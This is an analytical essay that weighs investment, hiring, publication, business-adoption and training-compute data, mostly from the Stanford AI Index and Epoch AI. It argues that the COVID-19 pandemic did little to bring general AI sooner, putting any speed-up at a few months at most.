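The total combines several kinds of deal. Private investment is money that chosen investors put into a company in return for new shares or debt. An acquisition counts when the buyer takes more than half of a company, and a minority stake when it takes less. Public offerings are sales of shares on the stock market. The chart in the 2021 report gives these amounts, in billions of dollars:

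| Kind of deal | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 38.7 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| Acquisitions | 8.5 | 18.9 | +10.4 |
| Public offerings and minority stakes | 1.7 | 6.7 | +5.0 |
| Total | 48.9 | 67.9 | +19.0 |

Acquisitions made up more than half of the increase, but they are a poor measure of new resources for research because the money goes to the acquired company's previous owners. Stanford HAI linked them to the pandemic, arguing that it had hurt small businesses and led to consolidation. But the two purchases it named were announced in 2019, before the pandemic: Nvidia's of the network-equipment maker Mellanox and Capgemini's of the engineering firm Altran. Mellanox cost about $7 billion. If the index counted the full price, that deal alone accounts for two-thirds of the rise in acquisitions.

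Private investment in AI rose by 9.3% in 2020, faster than the 5.7% of 2019 but far slower than the 59% of 2018. The number of companies receiving their first funding fell for the third year in a row.

### How much of it was medicine?

Companies using AI to discover drugs received $13.8 billion in 2020, a third of all private investment in AI. The report calls this "4.5 times higher" than in 2019. If that means 4.5 times as much, the 2019 figure was about $3.1 billion, and private investment in the rest of AI fell by a fifth, from $35.6 billion to $28.4 billion.

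In 2020, investment in drug discovery, the AI field closest to the emergency, jumped while investment in the rest of AI shrank. This is fairly good evidence that the virus changed where the money went, and a reason to doubt that it brought more money into AI generally that year. Investors may have had other reasons to like drug discovery, but this pattern would then be a strange coincidence.

Education, which the pandemic also disrupted, received $4.1 billion, much of it invested in one Chinese online-learning company. The effect did not last. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) gives about $1.2 billion for education technology in 2021, the year China's government restricted private tutoring, though the two reports may define the category differently.

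### The boom of 2021 and the fall of 2022

Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, to $93.5 billion. Medicine and health care received $11.3 billion, slightly less than data management and cloud computing and slightly more than financial technology. Much of the money went to fields with no obvious link to the virus.

The increase soon ended, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) reports that private investment fell by 26.7% in 2022, the first fall in a decade. Later editions revised the earlier figures because the data supplier keeps adding firms to its database. The table shows total corporate investment in billions of dollars, including the latest revision, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The last column projects investment at that edition's average growth rate for 2013 to 2019, about 39% a year.

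| Year | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2026 edition | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 48.9 | 95.6 | 103.3 | 103 |
| 2020 | 67.9 | 146.7 | 221.9 | 143 |
| 2021 | – | 276.1 | 360.7 | 198 |
| 2022 | – | 189.6 | 253.3 | 275 |
| 2023 | – | – | 201.0 | 381 |

The rise in 2020 is 39%, 54% or 115%, depending on the edition. The year assigned to a deal can also change between editions. The 2022 edition counted Microsoft's $19.8 billion purchase of the speech-recognition company Nuance in 2021, when it was announced, and the 2023 edition listed it as the largest acquisition of 2022, when it was completed.

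The latest figures put investment from 2020 to 2022 at 36% above the earlier trend. By the end of 2023, the running total was only 4% above it, so the boom looks more like investment brought forward than a lasting increase. This comparison may somewhat understate the pandemic's effect, because the trend assumes growth of 39% a year, which would probably have slowed at some point anyway.

Low interest rates explain the timing of the boom better than demand created by the virus does. The US Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022. If demand for AI to fight the virus had been the main cause, investment should have risen most in 2020 and stayed concentrated in medicine. Low rates should have helped nearly every field, inside AI and outside it, which is closer to what happened. According to the data firm CB Insights, venture funding for companies of all kinds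 roughly doubled in 2021 and fell by about a third in 2022, so AI did not do unusually well in the boom.

Interest rates can't fully explain the drop either. Private AI investment fell by 35.5% in the United States in 2022 and by 41.3% in China, where the central bank was cutting rates. Chinese start-ups also faced strict lockdowns and a government campaign against technology companies, and many depended on American investors.

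Central banks cut interest rates because of the pandemic, then raised them partly in response to inflation that the pandemic had helped cause, so a full account of its effects should include both changes. Anyone who attributes the boom of 2021 to COVID-19 should therefore also attribute some of the fall in 2022 to it.

Little of this money went to laboratories trying to build general AI. The largest private deal of 2022 was $2.5 billion for a Chinese maker of electric cars. Anthropic's $580 million funding round was the third-largest American deal, but only 0.6% of the year's private AI investment worldwide. Low interest rates may still have helped Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had grown enormously while rates were low. It is impossible to know whether another investor would have provided the money instead.

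The present AI boom does not depend on very low interest rates. Private investment in AI was $344.7 billion in 2025, more than in 2020, 2021 and 2022 together, although American rates were well above their pandemic level. Nearly half of it went to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

### Did more people go to work on AI?

The evidence on hiring in 2020 is mixed. Stanford HAI used LinkedIn data to calculate how many people with AI skills or AI jobs had started with a new employer, as a share of all LinkedIn members in a country. This rate rose in all 14 countries studied, to an average of 2.2 times its 2016 level.

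The number of American job advertisements asking for AI skills, however, fell from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. Stanford HAI's report calls this a fall of 8.2%, which comes from dividing by the 2020 total. Dividing by the 2019 total gives the correct figure of 7.6%. AI's share of all advertisements also fell, so employers cut back on AI jobs more than on other jobs. Of six countries, only the United States saw this share fall. Stanford HAI suggested that the pandemic or a more mature market might be responsible, and Brynjolfsson favoured the market explanation.

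The fall was short. The state figures in the 2022 edition add up to about 404,000 advertisements for 2021. If the two editions use the same counting method, that is 24% more than in 2019, or growth of about 11% a year.

The worldwide rise in AI hiring is less impressive than it looks. In later editions, Stanford HAI compared AI hiring with hiring in general and found that many countries peaked on this measure around 2020 and then fell back. We would expect such a peak if AI specialists could change jobs from home while employers in other fields stopped hiring, even if companies did not want unusually many AI specialists.

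Neither measure is much evidence about AGI research. A job advertisement counts as AI if it mentions one skill from a long list, which includes deep learning but also chatbots, remote sensing and robot programming. Doctorates are a little more relevant. American universities awarded 277 computer-science doctorates in AI and machine learning in 2020, slightly fewer than in 2019, and Stanford HAI thought the pandemic might have caused the dip. The number of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities who went abroad rose from 19 to 32.

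### Papers, conferences and lost time

Journals published 34.5% more AI papers in 2020 than in 2019, after a rise of 19.6% the year before. Stanford HAI listed the 2020 increase among its main findings. The increase is weak evidence that research sped up during the pandemic, because journal papers usually take months to pass review, and many of those published in 2020 must have described work finished before the pandemic.

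Preprints appear sooner than peer-reviewed papers, and their growth seems to have slowed. The number of AI papers on the main preprint server rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, an average of 45% a year. In 2020 the fastest-growing of the seven subject categories was robotics, at 35.8%, so the total cannot have grown by more than that. Language research grew by 35.4%. Any shift from robotics to language models caused by laboratory closures had not shown up in preprints by the end of the year.

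Attendance at nine large AI conferences almost doubled in 2020 as most of them went online. This shows that more people could watch the talks, but not that more people were doing research, since joining from home costs less than travelling to a conference. The organisers also didn't all count attendance the same way. A robotics conference reported 25,719 attendees after keeping its talks online for up to three months, another conference counted visitors to its website, and a third had to estimate because some people may have joined anonymously.

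Surveys of scientists measure the effect on research more directly. In April 2020 Kyle Myers and colleagues asked 4,535 scientists in the United States and Europe how their work had changed. Their average working week had fallen from 61 to 54 hours. Research time fell most in laboratory sciences such as chemistry and biology, by 30% to 40%, and least in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Scientists with a child under five lost considerably more time than otherwise similar colleagues.

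A follow-up by Jian Gao and colleagues found that research time had largely recovered by January 2021. But scientists who were not working on COVID-19 had started 36% fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. The fall was similar across fields, so it probably affected computer scientists too, and fewer new projects would have meant fewer papers a year or more later. Both surveys relied on scientists' own estimates. They covered the heads of research groups, mostly at universities, whereas companies were training the largest models.

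For companies, the best evidence is a study of 61,182 American employees of Microsoft during the first half of 2020. Longqi Yang and colleagues compared employees who started working from home because of the pandemic with those who already worked remotely, which helps separate the effect of remote work from other changes that spring. Remote work cut by about a quarter the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people outside their usual groups. The study did not measure whether their work got worse, but it does not support the idea that working from home helped researchers combine ideas from different fields.

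The evidence suggests that the pandemic slightly reduced the time and new ideas going into AI research in 2020, and that hiring recovered in 2021. It doesn't show a surge of researchers into the field.

### Did businesses adopt AI sooner?

McKinsey surveyed 2,395 people in business between 9 and 19 June 2020. The 1,151 whose organisations already used AI answered further questions about it. Stanford HAI reports how respondents thought the pandemic had affected their companies' investment in AI:

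| Industry | Decreased | No effect | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and drugs | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Cars and assembly | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| Financial services | 22% | 50% | 28% |
| Consumer goods and retail | 23% | 50% | 26% |
| Business, legal and professional services | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| Technology and telecoms | 23% | 52% | 24% |
| All industries | 23% | 50% | 27% |

In health care, four times as many companies increased their investment in AI as cut it. Carmakers were also more likely than most companies to increase investment, perhaps because lockdowns had closed their factories. In most other industries, nearly as many companies moved in one direction as in the other. The survey counted companies, not dollars, so one large cut could outweigh many small increases. It also took place only three months into the pandemic, when many managers can't have settled their plans.

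The share of companies using AI is a better test of adoption, and it hardly moved. In McKinsey's 2020 survey, about half of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business. The 2019 figure was 58%, but McKinsey had asked the question differently. The share was 56% in 2021 and, according to Stanford HAI, 55% in 2023. It jumped to 78% in 2024, after ChatGPT and similar products had spread. If the pandemic had brought adoption forward by years, most of that jump should have come earlier.

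This measure could miss some of the effect, because a company that used AI in one department in 2019 and in five by 2021 would count once in each year. But another measure, mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors, fell by 8.5% in 2020.

Reorganising work may have been the slow part of adopting AI, as it was with electricity. Brynjolfsson told Stanford HAI that redesigning a business and retraining its staff can cost up to ten times as much as the technology. A company that was short of cash and had its staff at home would have found that difficult.

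Polls by companies that sell AI products reported more dramatic results. Diana's *COVID-19 Is Not Slowing Artificial Intelligence Down* described a 2020 survey by Appen, which supplies data for training AI. Nearly half of the companies surveyed had accelerated their AI strategies, 20% of them "significantly", and Diana concluded that the pandemic was speeding AI up. But 82% of Appen's respondents already used AI, compared with about half of McKinsey's, so the poll mostly reached companies that were keen on it. Accelerating a strategy may also mean only changing a plan. Appen had an interest in showing customers that their competitors were moving ahead, and its poll had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the pandemic.

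Patent applications are harder to exaggerate, because they cost money and describe something specific. The economist Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues used software to analyze American applications and found that the share related to remote work more than doubled between January and September 2020. Inventors evidently responded to the pandemic within months, but they were working on problems such as video calls and remote access, and few of those inventions would have needed more general AI.

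The claim that businesses adopted AI sooner is therefore believable for health care and drug discovery, and possibly for carmaking, but the data don't support it for business as a whole. Technology and telecoms companies, the group most likely to include anyone working on general AI, were almost exactly as likely to cut their investment because of the pandemic as to raise it.

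## Did the largest models grow faster because of the pandemic?

Any effect of the pandemic on progress toward AGI would be easier to see in the amount of computation used by the few laboratories that train the largest models. Investment and hiring figures are of little use for studying those laboratories. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, considers training compute the best available predictor of a model's capability. It attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the past decade to greater scale.

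### Looking for a change of pace

In a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Roldán used compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model counted as notable if it had a highly cited paper, set a record on a recognised test, was historically important or reached many users.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the models lie along a straight line on a chart where each step up is a tenfold increase. Sevilla and Roldán compared this line with three alternatives: a line whose slope changes at some date, a line with a sudden jump, and a curve that keeps getting steeper. A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so their main score penalized flexibility. They also repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how often each alternative beat the straight line.

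| Models | Average growth over the whole period | Change of pace | Growth after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, from 2010 | 4.1 times a year | No clear change | – |
| Frontier models (the ten largest at the time of release), from 2010 | 5.3 times a year | Slowdown around 2018 | 4.2 times a year |
| The ten largest language models at the time of release, from June 2017 | About 10 times a year | Slowdown around mid-2020 | 5.0 times a year |

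If the pandemic had sped up frontier research, the largest models should have grown faster after 2020. The study found two changes in their growth rate, and both were slowdowns.

Growth among frontier models probably slowed between October 2016 and August 2019, before the virus appeared. The study's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computers available, so developers could scale them up very quickly. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers needed large dedicated clusters of chips and better hardware.

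The growth of language models slowed sometime between April 2019 and December 2021 (90% interval), but it would have slowed even without the pandemic. Language models started out far smaller than the largest game-playing systems and caught up with them at about the time of GPT-3. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

These results depend on several choices. The frontier figures leave out two versions of AlphaGo, whose training compute went mostly into simulated games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Leaving them out now looks right, because Epoch AI's later list of models puts each at less than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run of 2016. The definition of a frontier model also matters. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier Epoch AI paper, used a different definition and found that compute for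 the largest models had grown only 2.3 times a year since 2016.

The study also doesn't rule out an acceleration among notable models in general. A line that gets steeper fit the data better than a straight one in 42% of the resamplings. The best estimate for when the change happened was December 2018, but the 90% interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023, which is too wide to link an acceleration to the pandemic or to anything else.

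Epoch AI's 2026 figures, from *Trends in AI* (updated in November), show that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year for compute growth. The fivefold rate matches the 2024 result for the largest language models, so it is not evidence of a recent acceleration.

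### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

As a check, Sevilla and Roldán started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and came out in May 2020. GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model should by then have used

3 × 10<sup>23</sup> × 4<sup>2.8</sup> ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

which the study rounds to 10<sup>25</sup>. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The same calculation gives 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, and the estimate for that model is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

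This test is weaker than it looks because the fourfold rate comes partly from models released after 2020, including these two. A fairer test uses only information available when GPT-3 came out. Until June 2020, compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year among notable models and 6.9 a year among frontier models. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. GPT-4 is well inside that range, but the range is too wide to rule out a moderate pandemic effect in either direction.

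A dramatic effect could not have gone unnoticed in the data. If the pandemic had raised growth in training compute to tenfold a year, a model released in March 2023 would have used about nine times as much compute as GPT-4 did.

The models released between GPT-3 and GPT-4 are more informative about the pandemic years. The table shows the largest models as multiples of GPT-3, using figures from Epoch AI's list.

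| Released | Model | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Expected at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu) | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 8 | 13 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 68 | 48 |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 161 | 132 |

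For over 14 months after GPT-3, nobody is known to have trained a larger model. Lockdowns began to ease at about the start of that period. The record then stayed below the fourfold line until GPT-4. Starting the line from a record-breaking model tends to make later growth look slow, but if it started from AlphaStar, the largest run of 2019, Jurassic-1 would still be less than a third of the expected size.

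The table leaves out one doubtful case. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN, from September 2021, at 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would put the record back on the line that month. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives only 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for LaMDA, a Google model of the same size and family. Even with the higher figure, the record would have risen only slightly above the line before dropping below it again. The list is also incomplete, and a laboratory may have trained a larger model in secret.

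After the pause, seven models on the list, counting FLAN, passed GPT-3 in the last five months of 2021. This looks like rivals copying GPT-3's success once they had built the equipment.

### What came before the pandemic

Most of the decisions that led to GPT-3 came before the pandemic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Microsoft's chief technology officer warns that the company is years behind in large-scale AI |
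| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| January 2020 | OpenAI's researchers publish their paper on scaling laws |
| March 2020 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |
| May 2020 | Microsoft announces OpenAI's supercomputer, and OpenAI describes GPT-3 |
| 2022 | Microsoft delivers the machine that trains GPT-4 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The warning came in an email from Kevin Scott to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates. It became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. Scott (2019) wrote in *Thoughts on OpenAI* that he had been wrong to be dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing at games. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model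 with 340 million weights, because its computers weren't adequate. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this".

The investment followed less than six weeks later. OpenAI (2019) announced that it and Microsoft would build a computing platform that would "scale to AGI", and that its research needed a lot of capital for computing power. According to The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips in a pricey supercomputer* (2023), Microsoft agreed at the same time to build a huge supercomputer for OpenAI, without being sure it could.

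The business press was also covering the race to build AGI before the pandemic. In *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*, published on 20 January 2020, Kahn (2020) wrote that Microsoft had entered a "technological arms race" with Google's parent company. He reported that AGI was now a business plan as well as a research project, although many computer scientists thought it was decades away.

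*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) appeared the same month. It advised developers with more compute to use it mainly to train larger models. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gave similar reasons for the model's size. Language models had grown from 100 million weights to 17 billion within a few years, each increase had brought improvements, and prediction error had fallen smoothly with scale. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-3 with 175 billion weights.

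Microsoft described the supercomputer, which had 10,000 graphics processors, as a milestone in the partnership announced the year before. *Microsoft supercomputers*, a collection of the company's public statements, quotes one executive as saying Microsoft built it in 2019 and Scott as saying 2020. Even if Scott is right, the company must have planned a machine of that size well before March.

The decisions behind GPT-4 are harder to separate from the pandemic. Microsoft delivered the machine for it in 2022, so it probably committed the money in 2020 or 2021, when remote work was helping its cloud business. But by then Microsoft had also seen GPT-3. Kahn reported that before GPT-3, few researchers outside OpenAI believed larger networks would lead to general intelligence, and that one computer scientist asked whether the company had heard of diminishing returns. In its 2023 account of the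 partnership, Microsoft says the machines were built because of confidence in the results of greater scale, and doesn't mention the pandemic. Microsoft has reasons to tell the story this way, but the emails from 2019, which it never meant to publish, support this account.

Commentators at the time also credited scale. In a VentureBeat column soon after GPT-3 came out, Gary Grossman wrote that AGI might arrive much sooner than expected, because a larger network had proved so much more versatile.

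Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, used about as much compute as PaLM had seven months earlier, so ChatGPT did not depend on a record amount.

### Did the chip shortage reach AI?

The chip shortage that began in 2020 hit carmakers especially hard, because they rely on older, cheaper chips. Graphics cards for gamers were also scarce. There is much less evidence that the specialised processors in AI data centres were.

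Developers did get thousands of AI chips. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) lists 4,096 of Google's third-generation chips for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, and 6,144 of the fourth generation for PaLM. Nvidia used 3,072 of its newest processors in an experiment on large-scale training. These numbers are tiny by the chip industry's standards, and Google and Nvidia were using chips they had designed themselves. Smaller laboratories may have waited longer or paid more. DeepMind may have used the older generation because newer chips were scarce, or because it started training before they were ready.

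The possible effect of a chip shortage depends on how much of the growth in compute came from using more chips. Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, trained for about 1.5 times as long and had chips that were about 1.4 times as fast. If a shortage had stopped the number of chips from growing for a year without affecting the other two factors, the largest training run would have used about 40% less compute than otherwise. At fourfold growth a year, that loss would take four to five months to make up. The long pause after GPT-3 is consistent with such a delay, but also with rivals needing time to catch up.

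The supply of AI computing did surge later. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the pandemic had been the main cause, the surge should have come two or three years sooner.

### How far could extra money move the date?

Corporate investment in AI grew by about 40% in 2020, after 12% the year before. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 12%, investment was 1.40/1.12, or 1.25 times, what it would have been. Suppose this led to a permanent 25% increase in the compute behind the largest models. If that compute grows fourfold a year, every later milestone arrives earlier by

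ln 1.25 / ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years

or about two months. The calculation assumes that:

- the pandemic caused all of the extra growth in investment
- spending on the largest models rose by the same proportion as AI investment in general
- the increase never faded
- an extra dollar bought as much computing as before
- milestones depend only on the compute used for the largest models

The first three assumptions are generous to the claim that the pandemic brought AGI nearer. Much of the extra investment in 2020 paid for acquisitions, and the boom soon faded. The assumption that the increase would never fade is especially hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A budget that grows this fast depends on current revenue and investors' expectations, and it is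 hard to see how a somewhat larger budget in 2020 could still be making it 25% larger.

Fivefold instead of fourfold growth would matter more, because it adds another 25% every year.

| Change in the largest models' compute | How much sooner milestones arrive |
|---|---|
| One permanent 25% increase | 2 months |
| One permanent doubling | 6 months |
| Fivefold instead of fourfold growth for three years | 6 months |
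| Fivefold instead of fourfold growth for six years | 12 months |

Language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but there is no sign that the pandemic raised growth from fourfold to fivefold, as in the last row. The fourfold rate describes all frontier models from about 2018 to 2024, so it isn't a pre-pandemic baseline. Before June 2020, frontier models had been growing more than fivefold a year.

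Epoch AI's data are too imprecise to show a single 25% increase. The 90% interval for growth among the largest language models after mid-2020 is 3.1 to 7.3 times a year, and the two figures for Google's 137-billion-weight models differ by a factor of nearly four. A gain or loss of two months is therefore possible.

### Gains that compute figures would miss

Better methods can improve a model without any increase in compute. DeepMind showed this in March 2022 with Chinchilla, which used almost the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights, learned from about four times as much text, and did better on most tests. OpenAI's scaling-laws paper had recommended nearly the opposite balance between weights and text. Nothing about Chinchilla suggests that this discovery depended on the pandemic, but a study of compute would miss this kind of advance.

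If the pandemic had produced a burst of algorithmic advances, models from 2021 onwards would have needed less compute to reach a given score than the earlier trend predicted. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency could therefore be growing anywhere from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and that range is too wide to detect a 25% improvement.

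Any hidden effect may be smaller than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from larger compute budgets, because some methods save far more compute at large scale than at small scale. If so, efficiency rose mainly because compute did, and compute didn't jump during the pandemic.

Whether methods improve independently of compute also affects how far extra money could move the date. If they do, and effective compute grows twelvefold a year as 80,000 Hours estimates, a permanent 25% increase in compute brings the date forward by only ln 1.25 / ln 12 years, or about one month, because better methods would soon have provided the same increase in effective compute. If efficiency instead depends on compute, the gain stays at about two months.

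At that rate, the pandemic would have had to make training permanently 12 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been to bring AGI a full year nearer through better methods alone. Researchers would have had to make more than two extra years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms at a time when scientists were starting fewer new projects than usual. The clearest recent acceleration in what models can do came much later. *Trends in AI* dates it to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.
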